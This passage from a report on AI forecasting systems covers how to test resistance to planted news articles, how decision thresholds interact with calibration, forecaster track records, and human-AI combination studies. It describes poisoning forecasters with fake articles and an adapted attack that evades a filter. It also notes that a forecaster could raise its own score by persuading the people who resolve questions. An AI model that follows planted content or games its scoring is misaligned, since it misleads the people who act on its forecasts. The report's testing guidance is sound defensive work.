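| Scores with and without the attack | No, only whether the page misled the system | Brier scores | Share of forecasts in the right direction |
| Controls | None reported | Repeat runs and neutral articles | Repeat runs and genuine articles |
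| How often systems found the false report | Not tested | 84% of planted articles | 2% to 98% of runs, depending on the system and topic |
| Cost of defences on ordinary days | No defence tested | Brier scores, or share of genuine articles lost | Changed decisions, lost news and extra model calls |
| Attacker who knows the defence | No defence tested | Yes | Yes |

Researchers should measure accuracy on the same questions with and without the attack, and report separate results for cases where the attacker turned out to be right and those where the attacker was wrong. A sound test also needs repeat runs and harmless articles as controls.

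The test should report how often the system finds a planted article separately from how often it follows one it has read. A system that finds only 3% of planted articles but follows 80% of those it reads would have a low overall reversal rate, yet it could become much more vulnerable when its developer improves the search.

Large effects are easy to detect, but showing that a defence has completely stopped an attack takes many questions. It would take about 630 independent forecasts in each condition to reliably distinguish a reversal rate of 14% from a floor of 9%. Zhang and Stadie tested the combined defences on 80 questions or fewer, so a rate close to the floor doesn't prove that the attack had no effect.

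Tests should also measure the harm a defence does on days with no planted news, including how much genuine news it discards and how many decisions it changes compared with simply running the forecaster again without it. If the forecasts were already no better than chance, their accuracy can't reveal this harm, so testers should ideally use questions where reading the news clearly improves the forecast.

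Finally, the attacker in the test should know about the defence and be able to respond to it. Zhang and Stadie's filter removed 99.7% of the planted articles in the first test, but only 35% after a modest change to the attack.

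## Deciding how far to rely on an AI forecast

Suppose a firm can pay 10 to protect itself against an event that would otherwise cost it 100. Without protection, its expected loss is 100 times the event's probability, so protection is worth buying when that probability is above 10%. Byun and Wilder (2026) use the same rule in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, where an investment that pays 1 if it succeeds is worth making only if its chance of success is at least as high as its cost.

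An AI forecaster puts the probability at 5%, so the firm goes without protection. But if events that this forecaster rates at 5% happen 15% of the time, going without protection costs the firm 15 on average. The firm would have done better to ignore the forecast and pay the 10 for protection.

### Why the threshold can matter more than the ranking

A forecaster with a better Brier score can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose the firm faces three equally common kinds of event and follows one of two forecasters:

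| How often the event happens | Forecaster A's probability | Average cost of following A | Forecaster B's probability | Average cost of following B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| 15% | 5% | 15 | 15% | 10 |
| 80% | 80% | 10 | 60% | 10 |
| Average cost | | 9.0 | | 7.3 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.106 | | 0.116 |

A would rank higher on a leaderboard, but B saves the firm more money. B's error on the likely events is twice as large as A's error on the 15% events, but it does no harm because the firm would buy protection at either 60% or 80%. A's smaller error puts its forecast below the 10% threshold, so the firm doesn't buy protection when it should.

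It therefore helps to ask how wrong a forecast would have to be to change the decision. With this firm's threshold of 10%, a forecast of 60% would have to be 50 points too high, but a forecast of 5% would only have to be five points too low. Manipulation tests with planted news mostly count forecasts that cross 50%, but an article that lowers a forecast from 12% to 8% is enough to leave this firm unprotected.

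A forecaster often has few past forecasts near the threshold. If it gave 100 past events a 5% chance each and 15 of them happened, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 23%. The firm should still buy protection, because it doesn't need to be certain that the rate is above 10%. Buying protection would lose it 1 on average if the rate were 9%, but save it 13 if the rate were 23%.

### What to ask about a forecaster's record

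Few users will find 100 past forecasts on exactly their kind of question, so they have to judge how far other evidence applies. Five questions help:

- Did the forecaster commit to its answers before anyone knew the outcomes? In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus says it distrusts claims of parity with superforecasters that rest on backtests, partly because many of the papers admit problems with leakage.
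- Were the questions on similar subjects, with similar horizons?
- Did the current version of the system make the forecasts?
- Did the forecaster beat whatever the user would otherwise rely on, such as a market price or an official estimate?
- Could anyone gain by misleading the forecaster, and if so, has anyone tested how it copes?

### A routine economic release

Suppose a company wants to know whether US economic growth next quarter will exceed 2%. The government publishes the growth figure every quarter, so a forecaster can build a record on very similar questions, with each forecast made before the result is known. One quarterly series gives only four results a year, but a user can add monthly releases such as inflation and employment.

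Good baselines are also available for free. Econbrowser's *GDP's Trajectory* (2026) compares the average forecast from a Wall Street Journal survey of economists with running estimates from the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and New York. An AI forecaster that can't beat these adds little, but an AI forecast may differ from them for a good reason. For example, economists submitted most of the July survey forecasts before the war between the United States and Iran escalated again, and an AI forecaster could have read the later news.

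Traders can profit from a misleading forecast here too, and planted articles reversed about half of the opposing forecasts on economic releases in Zhang and Stadie's rebuilt systems. But the company can compare a surprising forecast with the central banks' estimates, which come from economic data rather than news reports. Relying on the forecast is reasonable if the forecaster has a good record on such releases and the forecast doesn't differ unusually from those estimates.

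### A contested political event

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly surveys experts and the public about the state of American democracy. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) sets forecasts from three AI companies beside those of 568 political scientists and the users of Metaculus. One question was whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the November 2026 elections:

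| Forecaster | Probability |
|---|---|
| Political scientists, after correction for pessimism | 14% |
| Metaculus users | 17% |
| Preseen | 26% |
| FutureSearch | 37% |
| Mantic | 42% |

An election official who thought preparations were worthwhile if the probability was above 20% would have prepared based on any of the AI forecasts, but not on either human group's forecast. The disagreement wouldn't have mattered to an official with a threshold of 50%, who wouldn't have prepared based on any of the forecasts.

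The forecasters' records don't show who was right. All three AI systems have ranked in the top ten of a Metaculus Cup, but few of those questions resembled this one, and there are few comparable elections to learn from. The experts have a more relevant record. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 past events and found that experts had overestimated the chance of bad outcomes, which is why the group now adjusts their forecasts. The AI systems have no comparable record, so nobody knows whether their higher figures need a similar correction.

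People also have stronger reasons to interfere. A campaign may want a crisis to look likely, and people who bet on political events can lose a lot of money over a single news report. Astral Codex Ten mentions what it calls rare cases of bettors threatening journalists to make them cover up information. Planted articles also had their largest effect on political questions. The official should treat the AI forecasts as a reason to investigate, and check the evidence behind them before making any expensive decision. Cheap preparations are easier to justify, since the two human forecasts average 15.5%, the three AI forecasts average 35%, and the midpoint between those averages is about 25%.

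### What a public record adds

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes each AI forecast with its date and the system's reasons. Questions stay on the page after they resolve, or after Metaculus annuls them, so a company can't quietly remove its failed forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov go further and run their benchmark on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter.

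Success stories without such a record are hard to assess. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That may well be true, but a reader can't tell how many similar systems lost money. Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* describes AI agents that beat the markets in predicting the state's 2026 primaries. This is a promising use, but results from one set of primaries depend heavily on one another.

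Bright Line Watch's comparison isn't quite even. Mantic made its forecasts on June 16, while the Metaculus figures are from August 11, so Metaculus users had eight more weeks of news.

The published reasons show that many of the largest disagreements were about the wording of the questions. One question was whether any state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. Metaculus users gave this 3% and Mantic 5%, but FutureSearch gave it 61% and Preseen 98%, because both allowed that an event that had already happened might count. Another question was whether the administration would alter or delay a major economic figure. The AI forecasts ranged from 14% to 85%, and they differed on whether delays caused by a government shutdown counted.

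The correlation between the Metaculus forecast and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 across the questions for 2025–2026. It was 0.88 for 2027–2028, when no past event could count, or 0.65 without the questions that had already resolved Yes for the earlier period. Anyone acting on a forecast should therefore read the rules for settling the question, because a 98% chance that it resolves Yes may not mean a 98% chance of the event they care about.

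### Forecasts that change what they predict

In two cases the AI forecasters noticed that an event had already happened. Metaculus users gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign, while Preseen gave 100% and FutureSearch 99%. The AI forecasters pointed out that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Metaculus then resolved the question as Yes. It also resolved a question about government contracts for political donors as Yes after FutureSearch cited a qualifying contract. It annulled a third question after the AI systems' evidence exposed faults in its wording.

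The AI systems had done useful research that the human crowd had missed. But a forecaster that can persuade the people who settle a question can also improve its own score. Bright Line Watch guarded against this by judging the evidence itself. In four other cases, it found the AI systems' evidence too weak to recommend a resolution.

Forecasts can also change the events they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 60% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They will rush if a trusted forecaster puts the chance of failure above 10%. A forecast of either 5% or 60% would be correct if published, so calibration can't show which one to publish. The forecaster's influence over the outcome grows with people's trust in it.

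A warning can instead prompt action that makes it wrong. Suppose a town has a 20% chance of flooding, or 2% if the council strengthens its defences. The council will do so only if the forecast is above 10%. No single figure can then be right, because any forecast above 10% lowers the true chance to 2% and any other leaves it at 20%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both figures and saying what each assumes. Testers then need to record whether the council acted, so that they score the right figure.

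### The case for wide use and the case for restraint

Alexander argues for using AI forecasters widely now, because they are roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters and far cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so only a few institutions do it, for a few very important questions. Most decisions get no careful forecast. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) similarly argues that when nobody has tested a policy in a randomized trial, an AI forecast only has to improve on the human guess that would otherwise guide the decision, even if it can't match a trial.

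FutureSearch put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres, at 1%, and Preseen put it at 2.2%. Alexander still supports the campaign for such a treaty, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which the systems had good track records. That is a fair reason, but people could use it to reject any forecast they dislike. Users can guard against this by deciding, before they see a forecast, which kinds of question they trust the forecaster on. The forecasts also don't settle whether to campaign, which depends on how much a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty.

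Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI, and is more cautious about relying on AI alone. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, its chief executive, Warren Hatch, argues that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". Systems that read today's news are less backward-looking than Hatch implies, and people also forecast badly when they have little evidence. Sparse data and changing conditions are therefore a better reason to distrust precise forecasts from anyone than to prefer human ones. Relying less on an AI forecast is most clearly justified when the forecaster has no relevant track record, someone has a motive to deceive it, and a mistake would have serious consequences.

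### Trials of people with AI help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial run in November 2023 with 991 people from the survey site Prolific. Participants answered six questions about quantities such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker chatbot that was told not to give forecasts.

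The average error was 24% lower than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% lower with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was within the margin of error. When the researchers left out a Bitcoin question with unusual results, the reductions were 41% and 29%.

Surprisingly, the biased assistant helped even though its own answers were off by between 13% and 471%. This may be because many people had little idea of the right order of magnitude, so even a poor estimate kept them from guessing wildly. If so, the benefit would be smaller for people who know the subject. The trial doesn't show whether people with AI forecast more accurately than AI alone, and its control group also had some access to AI.

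Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did make that comparison, in a pilot study with live questions from Polymarket. The 77 people whose results counted worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts:

| Forecaster | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
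| People who used AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with the AI did very well, but Ming grouped people after watching how they worked. Those nine also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so we can't conclude from the study that copying their method would help anyone else. Overall, the 42 people with AI scored about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone.

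### Combining forecasts without a conversation

A user can instead collect human and AI forecasts separately and average them. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) found that showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but that averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which groups that mixed people and models did better than groups of only people or only models. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in predicting the success of new ventures, combining the best expert with the best model was no better than using the model alone.

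These results are compatible, because the benefit of averaging depends on how accurate each forecaster is and how closely their errors are correlated. If two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated and average zero, a plain average beats the better forecaster only when the weaker one's squared error is less than three times as large. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of r, averaging multiplies the squared error by (1 + r)/2. The squared error then falls by half when r is 0, but by only 5% when r is 0.9.

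Byun and Wilder show that when people don't know how good an AI forecaster is, it is much easier for them to be sure of benefiting from it if its errors tend to be in the opposite direction to their own. On ForecastBench, they found a correlation of 0.96 between human and GPT-5 errors, which would leave almost nothing to gain. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising outcome makes both forecasts wrong in the same direction even if the reasoning behind them differed. The human forecasts also had a squared error of 0.514, more than twice that of always forecasting 50%, which suggests a fault in the data or its processing. For predictions of social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22.

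### When many users rely on similar models

AI models can share errors too. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. They scored each combination on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best combination used four of the models. Replacing Grok 4 lowered its score by about 1.7 points, although two other models were more accurate individually. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike. The researchers, who work at Mantic, chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that three different models became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts,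 while copies of the same model did not.

Agreement between two AI forecasters is weaker confirmation than it looks, especially if they use the same underlying model or have read the same articles. But Bright Line Watch's results show that full systems can still disagree widely, so users should check how similar two systems are rather than assume they are alike.

A forecasting error is more dangerous when many organisations act on it. Suppose ten banks each use a forecaster with a 10% chance of missing a coming crisis. On average, one bank will be unprepared whether they use the same forecaster or different ones. But the chance that all ten are unprepared is 10% if they use the same forecaster, compared with one in ten billion if they use different ones that err independently. A single planted article could also make ten different forecasters fail together if they all found it.

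Alexander expects prediction markets to settle disagreements between AI forecasters, since the most accurate systems will take money from the others. This should correct errors that only some systems make. But if most of the money follows models that share an error, the market price will contain it too. In a trial of only six questions, Schoenegger and colleagues looked for an early sign of this problem and did not consistently find that AI help made the crowd's combined forecast worse. Where a shared mistake would do serious harm, an organisation needs at least one check that doesn't depend on the same models, such as official data or a forecast people make before seeing the AI's answer.
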